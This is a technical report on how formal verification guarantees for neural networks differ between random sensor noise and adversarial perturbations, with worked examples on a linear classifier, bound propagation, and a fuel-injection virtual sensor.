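# Neural networks on noisy inputs: formal guarantees under sensor noise and how they differ from adversarial guarantees

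## Sensor noise, adversarial perturbations and network guarantees

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness values of a camera image, into another, such as a score for each object the image might show. Engineers fit the function to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, so nobody can tell from reading it how it will behave on a new input. The field of neural network verification tries to prove how a network will behave. A typical proof shows that the network's answer stays the same for every input in some region.

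A network's inputs can differ from their proper values for two reasons. Sensor noise shifts each reading from the true value by a random amount. Somebody may also change the input on purpose, with knowledge of the network, to make its output wrong. Researchers call this deliberate change an adversarial perturbation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, observed that adversarial perturbations had attracted a great deal of research and random corruption considerably less. Verification research has had the same bias, and most of its proofs cover the worst change within a set, whether or not a sensor would ever produce it.

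### Where sensor noise comes from

Cameras are a well-documented case. Standard 1288 of the European Machine Vision Association (EMVA, 2021) describes a pixel as a chain of conversions. Photons strike the pixel and release electrons, the electrons' charge becomes a voltage, an amplifier raises the voltage, and a converter rounds it to a whole number, the grey value.

Photons arrive at random, so the number of electrons a pixel collects in a fixed exposure fluctuates even under steady light. The count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared deviation from the mean) equals its mean. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons on average therefore has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 100 electrons, or 1 percent of the signal. At an average of 100 electrons, the standard deviation is 10, or 10 percent. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021) point out in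 *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* that this "shot noise" would remain even in a perfect sensor.

The read-out electronics add noise of their own, which EMVA models as a bell-shaped distribution whose width does not depend on the light. Rounding adds an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere within one grey level, with a variance of 1/12. The variances add up:

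σ_y² = K² (σ_d² + σ_e²) + 1/12

Here σ_y² is the variance of the grey value, K the number of grey levels per electron, σ_d² the variance from the electronics and σ_e² the variance from photon counting. With one grey level per electron, electronic noise of 5 electrons and a mean of 100 collected electrons, the variance of the grey value is 25 + 100 + 1/12, or about 125, of which rounding contributes only the 1/12. The standard deviation is therefore about 11 grey levels.

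Wei and colleagues measured cameras in very low light and found that read-out noise produces large errors more often than a Gaussian distribution would. They also found that part of the noise shifts all pixels in a row together, and that the errors do not always average out to zero.

Sensor error includes calibration error as well as noise. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the official vocabulary of metrology, defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. It divides this error into a random part, which varies unpredictably between repeated measurements and is generally assumed to have a mean of zero, and a systematic part, which repetition does not average away. An example of the systematic part is a camera's black level, the value the sensor returns in total darkness, which software subtracts from every pixel. *Why Low-Light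 Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the black level recorded in an image file can be wrong because the true level changes with exposure time and sensor temperature. Low-light processing may then amplify the mistake a hundredfold or more.

Instruments also change as they age. JCGM's entry for *instrumental drift* limits the term to changes over time in the instrument's own properties, which excludes an offset that varies with temperature. The distinction matters little for a network, because in both cases the same error persists across successive readings.

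All of this fits into one line of notation. Let x₀ be the nominal input, the reading that an ideal, noise-free sensor would have given, and let η (eta) be a random vector, a list of random numbers with one entry per input. The actual reading is

x = x₀ + η

The noise model is the probability distribution assumed for η. It may depend on x₀, as it does for shot noise, because brighter pixels fluctuate more. One can model a calibration offset as a nonzero mean of η or as a single random number shared by every pixel in an image, which is how Mohammadi and colleagues treat the black-level error.

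### Networks, boundaries and distances

Most networks in the verification literature alternate linear layers with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W and adds a list of constants b, giving Wx + b. A ReLU then computes max(0, z) for each number z in the result, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, write a network as a stack of such pairs with one more linear layer at the end. The ReLUs keep the stack from reducing to a single linear layer and make the network piecewise linear, with a number of pieces that can be very large.

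A classifier returns the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary, where the answer switches from one class to another, is the set of inputs for which the two highest scores tie. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is a flat plane (a hyperplane in higher dimensions). In a network with ReLU activations, it is made of flat pieces joined at angles.

Two norms are common for measuring how far an input lies from the boundary. The Euclidean norm of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is ordinary geometric length. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The two can differ greatly for the same change. Adding 0.01 to each of an input's 3,072 entries makes a change with a maximum norm of 0.01 and a Euclidean norm of 0.01 × √3,072, about 0.55. From here on, "length" and "distance" are Euclidean unless stated otherwise.

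### Gaussians and covariance

The most common noise model is the Gaussian (normal) distribution, the bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and standard deviation σ. Its cumulative function Φ (phi) gives the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given value. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2) is about 0.023, and the values drop very fast after that. For noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the probability of a value below −t is Φ(−t/σ), which depends only on how many standard deviations the threshold lies from the mean.

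When there are many inputs, we also need to know how their noise is correlated. The covariance matrix Σ (capital sigma) contains this information. Each diagonal entry is the variance of the noise in one input, and each off-diagonal entry is the covariance of the noise in two inputs, which is positive if their errors tend to have the same sign. If the noise is independent across inputs, every off-diagonal entry is zero. If a disturbance with variance σ_row² adds the same random amount to every pixel in a row, each pair of pixels in that row has covariance σ_row².

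The off-diagonal cells have large effects. Averaging 100 pixels cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth if the noise is independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if the pixels share one error. More generally, if a linear function multiplies the noise by weights w, the variance of the result is wᵀΣw, which is the sum of all the cells in the table, each multiplied by the weights of its two inputs. EMVA's standard assumes that noise is independent between pixels. It excludes cameras that sharpen or denoise the image before delivering it, or fill in colours from neighbouring pixels, because such processing breaks this assumption.

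### Bound propagation on one neuron

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which tools try to prove statements about infinitely many inputs. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on the input, a condition on the output and a time limit. For example, a tool might have to determine whether a classifier of handwritten digits keeps its answer for one image as long as no pixel changes by more than a given amount. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels out 15 correct ones.

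The basic technique, bound propagation, computes limits on the network's output, layer by layer, that hold for every input in a region. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2), where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) states the rule in terms of the centre and half-width of each interval. Applying the linear step to the centres, 0.5 and 0.2, gives 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2. Applying it to the half-widths, both 0.1, with the absolute values of the weights and without the constant, gives 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5. The sum before the ReLU therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Since a ReLU never decreases, applying it to these two ends gives the bounds on the neuron's output, 0 and 0.7. The next layer takes this interval as its input, and the process repeats until the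 last layer.

The limits are always valid, but they can be loose. Suppose the next layer subtracts the neuron's output from an exact copy of it. The true difference is 0 for every input, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −0.7 to 0.7 because it does not track which neurons depend on the same inputs. According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the intervals tend to widen as the number of layers grows because interval arithmetic ignores these dependencies.

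Current tools lose less precision than plain intervals. α-CROWN, which *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes step by step, bounds each ReLU with straight lines, so the bounds in later layers still depend on z. On the range from −0.3 to 0.7, the line 0.7z + 0.21 lies on or above the ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. The difference between the neuron and its copy is then at most (0.7z + 0.21) − αz. With α = 0.7, the z cancels and the limit is 0.21, less than a third of what plain intervals gave. Other values of α give a looser limit here, and the program searches for the best one.

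α,β-CROWN, the tool that took first place in the 2026 competition, combines this with branch and bound, a search that splits a hard problem into easier cases. In the example one split is enough. Where z is positive the ReLU returns z, where z is negative it returns 0, and in both cases the computed difference is exactly 0. The price is that each further split can double the number of cases.

Bound propagation starts from a bounded region, so it suits adversarial perturbations with a stated maximum size. It suits Gaussian noise less well because no bounded region contains every value the noise can take.

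### A linear classifier with 3,072 inputs

In one case no bounds are necessary, because a few lines of algebra give exact answers for both kinds of disturbance. Take a linear classifier with two classes and 3,072 inputs. That is the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of test images, and Ford and colleagues use the same dimension for a similar calculation. The classifier computes the score

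s(x) = w · x + b

where w · x means the sum of all inputs, each multiplied by its weight. It answers with the first class if the score is positive and with the second if it is negative. Rescale w and b together so that w has length 1; the boundary stays where it was, and the size of the score now equals the distance from the input to the boundary. Let the nominal input x₀ belong to the first class and have a score of 0.5. Let the noise be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, independently in each input. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a tenth of the full range and makes a visibly grainy picture. Assume finally, as Ford and colleagues do, that the disturbance never changes which answer is correct.

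An adversary who adds a vector δ to the input changes the score by w · δ. For a given length of δ, the score falls most when δ points directly opposite to w, and it then falls by the length of δ. The shortest perturbation that brings a score of 0.5 down to zero therefore has length 0.5.

The noise vector is much longer. Each of its 3,072 entries has an average square of 0.1² = 0.01, so its squared length averages 30.72 and its length is typically about √30.72 ≈ 5.54.

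The noise changes the score by w · η, which is Gaussian because it is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians. Its variance is wᵀΣw. Here Σ is diagonal with every diagonal entry equal to 0.01, and w has length 1, so the variance is 0.01. The score therefore has a standard deviation of 0.1, the same as a single input, regardless of the number of inputs. An error occurs when w · η falls below −0.5, which is five standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this is Φ(−5), about 2.9 in ten million.

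So for the same input and decision boundary, the typical noise vector is eleven times as long as the perturbation an adversary needs, yet noise causes an error in fewer than one in three million readings. The classifier's robustness to noise therefore cannot be explained by the noise being small.

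## Two definitions of robustness: every perturbation, or most

The literature has two definitions of robustness. One requires a classifier to withstand every perturbation, and the other requires it to withstand only most of those that noise produces. Whether the linear classifier counts as robust depends on which definition is used.

Take a network f and a nominal input x₀, and call an output correct if it meets the stated requirement, which for a classifier means the right class. A worst-case guarantee consists of a set B of perturbations and a proof that

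for every δ in B, f(x₀ + δ) is correct.

A probabilistic guarantee consists of a noise model for η, a small number ε (epsilon) and a proof that

P( f(x₀ + η) is correct ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The first statement is false if even one δ fails, however unlikely a sensor is to produce it. The second allows failing perturbations as long as their total probability is at most ε. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, associates the worst-case definition with security and the probabilistic one with safety and reliability, where keeping the risk below an agreed threshold is enough. Both statements concern one nominal input; Zhao calls the average over all the inputs a network will receive "total statistical robustness".

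Many papers combine the two definitions by drawing the noise from inside a ball. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives the noise zero probability outside a stated radius. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) makes every point of the ball equally likely, so the failure probability is the share of the ball's volume where the network is wrong. That share is convenient, but Gaussian noise has no maximum length and does not spread evenly over a ball, so this report defines the noise model separately from the ball.

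### Noise ignores the weights

*Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise* (2023) distinguishes an attack from noise by the fact that someone constructs the attack, usually by optimization. A proof cannot use this intent directly, but it can use how the perturbation depends on the network. An adversary chooses the perturbation δ(x₀, W) after seeing the input x₀ and the weights W, while the distribution of the noise η is the same whichever network receives the sensor's output. In the running example, the adversary subtracts half of w from the image, whereas the noise has no tendency to point in that direction.

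Training on noisy images does not change this, because the weights depend on the noise in the training images but not on the noise in the next sensor reading.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the adversary has complete knowledge of the network. They take this from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. Perturbations can also be partly random and partly adversarial, such as the "semi-random" ones in *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), which an adversary picks from a randomly chosen subspace.

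The two definitions coincide when all we know about the perturbation's distribution is that it lies on B. Suppose we want a failure probability below 1 under every such distribution. If B contains even one failing δ, the network always fails under the distribution that puts all its probability on δ. The guarantee therefore requires that B contain no failing δ, which is the worst-case guarantee. We can thus think of an adversary as a noise source when we know only the noise's limits.

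### Which guarantee implies which

A worst-case proof also gives a probabilistic guarantee if we know the probability that the noise falls within the set of perturbations the proof covers. Suppose the proof covers every perturbation in a set B, and the noise η falls in B with probability 99.9 percent. The network can then fail only when η falls outside B, so its failure probability is at most 0.1 percent.

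Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, compare the two guarantees on one scale. They give each output a safety level, which is zero or more when the output is safe. The deterministic robustness level is the lowest safety level among all outputs the noise can produce. The probabilistic robustness level is the largest number that the safety level reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The deterministic level never exceeds the probabilistic one, and the two are equal at ε = 0.

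In the running example, the score can serve as the safety level. Gaussian noise can take any value, so the deterministic level is minus infinity. A Gaussian variable falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its mean with probability 0.001, so the probabilistic level for ε = 0.001 is 0.5 − 3.09 × 0.1 = 0.191.

The converse is false, because a network can meet the probabilistic requirement even when no worst-case proof is possible on a set holding 99.9 percent of the noise. One such set is a ball around x₀. The squared length of η, divided by 0.01, is a sum of 3,072 squared standard Gaussians, which is below about 3,320 with probability 99.9 percent, so the ball's radius is √33.2, or about 5.76. An adversary can reach the decision boundary with a perturbation of length 0.5. The lowest score in the ball is 0.5 − 5.76 = −5.26, so no worst-case proof can succeed there, although the classifier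 errs only three times in ten million under random noise.

A smaller ball doesn't help. The proof succeeds only for a radius below 0.5, and the probability that the noise falls in such a ball is below 10^-2500. Boxes, the usual starting point for bound propagation, fail as well. A box with equal sides needs a half-width of about 0.51 to hold 99.9 percent of the noise. At its worst corner, the score falls by 0.51 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is at least 1 for a weight vector of length 1, so the drop exceeds the 0.5 that the proof allows.

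The worst-case proof fails because of the set's shape. The half-space of noise vectors for which w · η is at least −0.309 also contains 99.9 percent of the noise, but the lowest score in it is 0.191, so the worst-case proof succeeds there. A probabilistic guarantee holds exactly when some set containing at least 1 − ε of the noise is free of failures, since the set of all harmless perturbations is then such a set. A linear classifier's weights indicate which set to use, but finding a suitable set for a deep network can be very hard.

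Methods based on worst-case bounds can certify larger perturbations if they tolerate rare failures. When *PROVEN* (2018) lowered the required probability of robustness from 100 to 99.99 percent, the perturbation size it could certify grew by up to 78.9 percent for small networks and 32.8 percent for large ones.

### The case for accepting rare failures

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argued early on that networks outside hostile settings need only a probabilistic guarantee. Their definition compares pairs of inputs:

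P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x and x′ are two random draws from the distribution of inputs the network receives in use, f returns a list of scores, and the double bars stand for a norm. If the two inputs lie within a distance r of each other, then with probability at least 1 − ε their outputs differ by at most k times that distance. A function that satisfies the inequality for every pair is called Lipschitz continuous with constant k. *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, a follow-up paper by Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, therefore renamed the property "probabilistic Lipschitzness". With ε = 0 and no limit on r, the property becomes ordinary Lipschitz continuity.

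This definition is a poor guide to errors under sensor noise. The linear classifier satisfies it with k = 1 and ε = 0 for any distribution of inputs, because w has length 1 and so no change to the input can move the score by more than the change's own length. This holds even for an image with a score of 0.05, where noise flips the answer in 31 percent of readings. Also, x′ is a separate input that lies near x, not a noisy reading of x, and two randomly drawn images are seldom that close. The requirement that the two inputs be close also complicates proofs, as Mangal and colleagues found in the follow-up, because an algorithm has to track the probability that the inputs are close as well as the probability that the network behaves well on them.

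The argument behind the definition carries over to sensor noise. It assumes that a network's inputs come from some real-world probability distribution. Mangal and colleagues admit that this distribution is usually unknown and suggest using a standard one instead, which weakens the result because a proof for one distribution need not hold for another. Sensor noise is easier to handle because one needs only the distribution of the error around a nominal reading, not the distribution of all images a camera might see. Physics and measurement supply a candidate for this error distribution.

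They also reject global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a distance r of each other to get the same answer. They consider it too strong because most real networks are likely to violate it. In fact, if any list of numbers may be an input, every classifier that uses more than one class violates it, because inputs on opposite sides of the decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. A companion note, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, adds that training is random, so it is unlikely to produce a network that is right everywhere.

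This criticism does not apply to local worst-case guarantees, which cover only the area around one input. Mangal and colleagues object to these guarantees on the grounds that somebody has to pick the inputs, with no principle to guide the choice. But a probabilistic guarantee for a single nominal input has the same weakness.

The probabilistic definition assumes that, without an adversary, nearby inputs are not equally likely and a failure at a very unlikely one may be acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm the failure does, which the definition leaves out. One error in three million readings may be fine for a camera that sorts parcels but intolerable for one that triggers an emergency brake. Making ε smaller helps only while nobody is looking for the failures. An attacker who profits from an error will seek out an input that causes it, and that input's rarity under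 noise offers no protection.

Carlini and colleagues also argue for studying worst cases where no attacker exists, because random testing can hardly tell a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails. A million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) warns that a system trained in a noisy environment may retain catastrophic failure modes that never appeared in training. *Get Global Guarantees* objects that no finite number of samples can verify a probabilistic guarantee, so in practice one can claim only that the guarantee probably holds.

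These are good objections to testing, but not to the definition. The figure of 2.9 in ten million for the linear classifier came from a formula, without any random trials, and a formula can establish a probability of one in a billion just as well. Carlini and colleagues are right that if a strong adversary cannot make a system fail, random noise probably won't either, at least within the perturbations the adversary was allowed. But if an adversary can make a system fail, that is much weaker evidence that noise will, as the linear classifier shows.

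The assumption that there is no adversary needs support. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) gives an example of such support in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an autonomous system. The safety case treats attacks separately from natural variation such as sensor noise, dust on the lens and bad weather, and excludes attacks only because the system's risk analysis had rated them as negligibly likely.

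### Sensor noise as a bounded set

A worst-case guarantee can also cover ordinary sensor noise. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) applied one to a network that estimates how much fuel has entered an engine. Such a network is called a virtual sensor because it computes a quantity from the readings of other sensors. Their network has a single hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it must fit into an engine controller. Its inputs are a series of readings from one sensor and a single reading from another, all scaled to between 0 and 1.

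The researchers allowed an error of up to 1 percent in each reading of the first sensor and 0.1 percent in each reading of the second, based on the noise they saw in the measurements. They compared ordinary training, training on randomly perturbed examples and provably robust training by mean relative error, which is the estimate's error as a percentage of the true quantity, averaged over 1,000 test cases. The robust method computes a lower and an upper limit on the network's output over all the allowed errors, and adjusts the weights to bring even the limit further from the true value close to it.

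| Training | No noise | Random noise | Attack | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |
| On random noise | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% |
| Provably robust | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% |

The random noise was uniform over the allowed set. For the attack, a search program adjusted the readings step by step to increase the error. The last column comes from an exact solver, which was practical because the network was small. It took 15 to 20 minutes to solve all 1,000 cases.

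Robust training lowered the worst-case error from 45.63 to 16.51 percent, and the proof covers every error pattern in the set. But under random noise the standard network had a lower error than the robustly trained one, 8.76 percent against 10.89 percent. An engineer who trusts the uniform noise model and cares about average error should therefore prefer the standard network, or the one trained on random noise. Methods such as *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) try to balance average and worst-case performance.

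The guarantee of 16.51 percent limits only the average over the test cases. For the smallest fuel quantities, the lowest fifth of the range, the corresponding limit is 34.52 percent. Wong and colleagues concede that the sensor may never face a worst-case perturbation in practice. They value the limit as a specification that an engineer can hold the component to without knowing how the noise is distributed.

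Control engineers have long treated measurement noise this way. *Probabilistic Optimal Estimation and Filtering under Uncertainty* (2012) explains that the approach guards against noise that "may be very malicious" and gives more pessimistic bounds than a random model. *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* (2026) calls it appropriate when physics limits the sensor's error or the manufacturer certifies its accuracy, and gives the example of a laser range finder with a repeatability of ±3 cm. Such a figure supports a worst-case proof only if it is a true limit, not a typical spread. The 1 percent in the fuel study came from observed noise levels, so the guarantee does not hold if a reading is off by more than that.

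A set is a good model when the error has a hard limit and an unknown distribution, or when the error isn't random. It is a poor model for many independent errors because it includes the case where all of them push the output in the same direction, which almost never happens when errors are independent.

### Offsets, dead pixels, rounding and spoofing

Some real sensor faults don't fit the category of noise or attack. A constant calibration offset is the most troublesome. Suppose each of the linear classifier's 3,072 weights is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018. An offset that lowers every input by 0.01, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, lowers the score by 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55. This makes the score slightly negative, and with the noise added, the classifier gets 71 percent of readings wrong. If half of these weights were negative instead, the same offset would have no effect on the score.

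The offset counts as noise under the formal test because nobody used the network's weights to choose it, but it stays the same from one reading to the next. A failure probability calculated over all cameras from a factory would therefore not describe any individual camera, since the network would almost always be right on some cameras and mostly wrong on others.

A combined guarantee fits better, with a set of possible values for the offset and a distribution for the rest. If calibration limits the offset to 0.005 in either direction, the score before noise is at least 0.5 − 0.277 = 0.223. For every offset within this limit, the noise then causes an error with probability at most Φ(−2.23), about 1.3 percent. This guarantee assumes no distribution for the offset. *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) notes of a related technique that set-based methods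 work for errors that are not random, as long as the bound is valid.

A dead pixel returns the same value in every image, so its error can be as large as the full range of brightness. Limiting the size of each error therefore doesn't help, and the natural set contains all images in which one input is wrong by any amount. For the linear classifier with equal weights, one stuck input changes the score by at most 0.018. But if a single weight were 0.6, losing that input could change the classification.

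Attackers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel of their choice, whereas the location of a manufacturing defect doesn't depend on the network's weights. If all inputs are equally likely to fail and only one of the 3,072 is critical, about 0.03 percent of cameras with one dead input will have the dangerous fault. The worst-case guarantee therefore fails for this classifier, but the probabilistic one holds for ε = 0.001, even though it doesn't protect the cameras that have the fault.

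Rounding error lowers the score only slightly, even in the worst case. A camera with 256 grey levels rounds each input by at most half a level, or 0.00196 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the weight vector has 3,072 entries and Euclidean length 1, the absolute values of its entries sum to at most √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so rounding can lower the score by at most 0.00196 × 55.4 ≈ 0.11. The score stays positive for any such weights, so the guarantee doesn't require a noise model.

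With 16 grey levels, the limit rises to 1.85 and the worst-case proof fails for equal weights. Under the usual random model, which treats rounding as uniform and independent across inputs, an error would still be practically impossible because the score's standard deviation would be only 0.019. But that model can be badly wrong, for example in a nearly noise-free image of an evenly lit wall, where all pixels round in the same direction and the rounding error acts like a calibration offset.

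Spoofing means feeding a sensor a false signal, for instance by shining a laser into a camera. The network receives the false signal as an ordinary reading. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signal to serve their purpose, so a probabilistic guarantee does not apply. A worst-case guarantee applies only if the attacker cannot go outside the set of perturbations it covers, and someone who controls the light falling on a sensor isn't limited to small changes. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the usual limits on a perturbation's norm match real threats poorly.

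An attacker who knows nothing about the network can also do harm by flooding the sensor with random interference. This interference counts as noise because it does not depend on the network's weights, but the attacker chooses its distribution. If it triples the standard deviation in the running example from 0.1 to 0.3, the failure probability rises from 2.9 in ten million to Φ(−1.67), or almost 5 percent.

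## Why random noise does less harm than a chosen perturbation

In the running example, a typical noise vector is eleven times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, yet noise changes the answer in fewer than one reading in three million. This is because the effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its length. We can split any noise vector into a part along w, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary, and a part parallel to the boundary. Only the part along w changes the score, however long the parallel part is.

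If a vector of length 1 points in a random direction in d dimensions, the squares of its d entries sum to 1. Every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/d. We can choose the coordinate axes so that one lies along w, which means the squared component along w also averages 1/d. The component along w is therefore typically about 1/√d of the vector's length.

With 3,072 inputs, 1/√d is about 0.018. Multiplying this by the noise's typical length of 5.54 gives 0.1, the standard deviation of the score. A noise vector is typically within about one degree of parallel to the boundary. To cross a boundary 0.5 away, a vector of typical length would have to tilt at least 5.2 degrees toward it, and hardly any do.

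A random vector needs a length of √d × 0.5, or about 27.7, for its typical component to reach the boundary, while an adversarial perturbation needs a length of only 0.5. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers the two lengths differ by a factor proportional to √d. They offered this to explain why, in earlier experiments, neural networks withstood random noise but failed under tiny adversarial perturbations.

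Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned the geometry into a bound on the failure probability. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, and every noise vector in a ball of radius R is equally likely, then

P(the noise crosses the boundary) ≤ ½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2).

For r = 0.5, R = 5.54 and d = 3,072, the bound is 1.8 in a million, about six times the exact probability for Gaussian noise. With the same r and R but d = 10, about 39 percent of noise vectors would cross the decision boundary.

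This comparison fixes the length of the noise vector, but with a real sensor that length grows with the number of inputs. If the sensor adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each input, the length grows as √d, which exactly cancels the shrinking of the fraction that lies along w. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−5) for any number of inputs, so adding pixels to a camera does not lower it.

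The argument's premises are that the noise's direction does not depend on the decision boundary, that the noise spreads over many dimensions, and that the boundary is nearly flat within the distance the noise reaches.

### An adversary with a few random directions

The same reasoning covers perturbations that are partly random and partly chosen. Suppose an adversary may combine only m randomly picked directions, which together span an m-dimensional subspace. The best choice is to follow the projection of w onto that subspace. By the symmetry argument, the squared length of this projection averages m/d, so the adversary needs a perturbation of about

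√(d/m) × the distance to the boundary.

With m = d this is the ordinary adversarial perturbation, and with m = 1 it is the random case.

*Robustness of classifiers* proves the formula with explicit constants. For 250 or more directions, the length needed is between about 0.89 and 1.14 times the estimate with high probability. For a single direction, the proved range is wider, from 0.31 to 33 times the estimate, because one random direction can be almost parallel to the boundary. In the running example, the length needed is above 41 for half of all random directions and above 440 for one in twenty.

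If the adversary controls 1 percent of the dimensions, the formula gives a factor of √100 = 10, so a perturbation ten times the adversarial length is enough to cause an error. For the linear classifier, this is a perturbation of length 5.0 within 31 directions. That is shorter than the typical noise vector, which almost never causes an error. A probabilistic guarantee therefore doesn't protect against an adversary with even a small amount of control over the noise.

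The directions need not be strictly random either. In one demonstration, the perturbation could contain only the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in many sizes and positions, which gave about one direction for every 228 dimensions of the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label the image a pineapple.

### Correlated noise, sparse noise and rounding

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the result to other noise models. They scale the noise up until it changes the answer with a chosen probability ε, and divide that scale by the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ and a linear classifier, the ratio is, up to constants that depend only on ε,

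‖w‖ / ‖√Σ w‖.

Here √Σ is the matrix whose square is Σ, and the variances in Σ sum to 1 so that different noise models have the same overall size. The denominator equals √(wᵀΣw), the standard deviation of the score. Noise therefore does harm only by spreading out the score, as the running example suggested.

For independent noise of equal variance, each diagonal entry of Σ is 1/d and the ratio is √d. The ratio is also √d for correlated noise, whatever its variances, if w has components of equal size along all the noise's principal directions, which are the perpendicular directions in which the noise varies independently. If all the noise lies along w, the ratio falls to 1, so the noise can cause an error at the same length as an adversarial perturbation. Noise with no component along w can be arbitrarily large without causing an error.

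Franceschi and colleagues also treat noise that is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ball of the p-norm. The p-norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its absolute entries raised to the power p, so p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm, and the maximum norm is the limit as p grows. They measure the adversarial perturbation in the same norm. The ratio, again up to constants, is

d^(1/p) × ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

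For 3,072 inputs, it takes these values:

| Noise | Classifier uses one input | Equal weights | Weights in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 (a few large errors) | 3,072 | 55 | about 222 |
| p = 2 (Euclidean ball) | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Maximum norm (like rounding) | 1 | 55 | about 44 |

The gap between random noise and a chosen perturbation is smallest when a classifier uses only one of its inputs. Suppose its score is the value of that input, 0.5, and its answer is wrong if the score falls below zero. If each of its 3,072 inputs receives an independent error, equally likely to lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6, the answer is wrong in 8.3 percent of readings. An adversary who may change every input by the same limited amount needs a limit of 0.5, only slightly less than the noise's maximum of 0.6, because changing the other 3,071 inputs has no effect on the score.

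With equal weights, the noise would have to range over about ±0.63 to produce the same failure rate, so it does almost the same harm as before. But the adversary now needs to change each input by only 0.009. The difference arises because the adversary can make small changes to many inputs that all push the score the same way.

The one-input classifier still has a ratio of 55 in the Euclidean row, but only because the length of the noise vector includes errors in the 3,071 unused inputs, which do not affect the score. A large ratio between noise and adversarial lengths therefore does not show that a classifier handles sensor noise well.

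To test the predictions, Franceschi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They fitted one constant to the classifier's results and used the same value for VGG-19, a deep network that sorts ImageNet photographs into a thousand classes. For every p they tried, the formula accurately predicted the noise level that changes 1.5 percent of answers. This supports the formula for common errors but is weak evidence about errors as rare as one in a million.

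They also predicted how coarsely an image can be rounded before VGG-19 classifies it differently. Across 8,000 images, the prediction was a good approximation, and most images kept their class when stored with as few as 3 bits. The experiment used dithering, which varies the rounding between neighbouring pixels, so it did not test the evenly lit wall, where all pixels round in the same direction.

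### How flat the boundary must be

A deep network's boundary is curved, so the square-root law holds only if the curvature is limited. *Robustness of classifiers* defines the curvature as 1/R, where R is found by fitting balls against the boundary. Each boundary point has a largest ball that touches it from inside one class and a largest ball that touches it from inside the other. R is the smallest radius among all these balls, over the whole boundary. A plane has curvature zero because balls of any size fit on both sides.

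The theorem for nonlinear classifiers then requires

R ≥ 5 × ζ × (d/m) × the distance to the boundary,

where ζ (zeta) depends on m and on how confident one wants to be. With 3,072 inputs and purely random noise, m = 1, the factor 5d/m alone is 15,360. For the paper's example setting, ζ is about 1,087, which raises the requirement to roughly 17 million times the distance.

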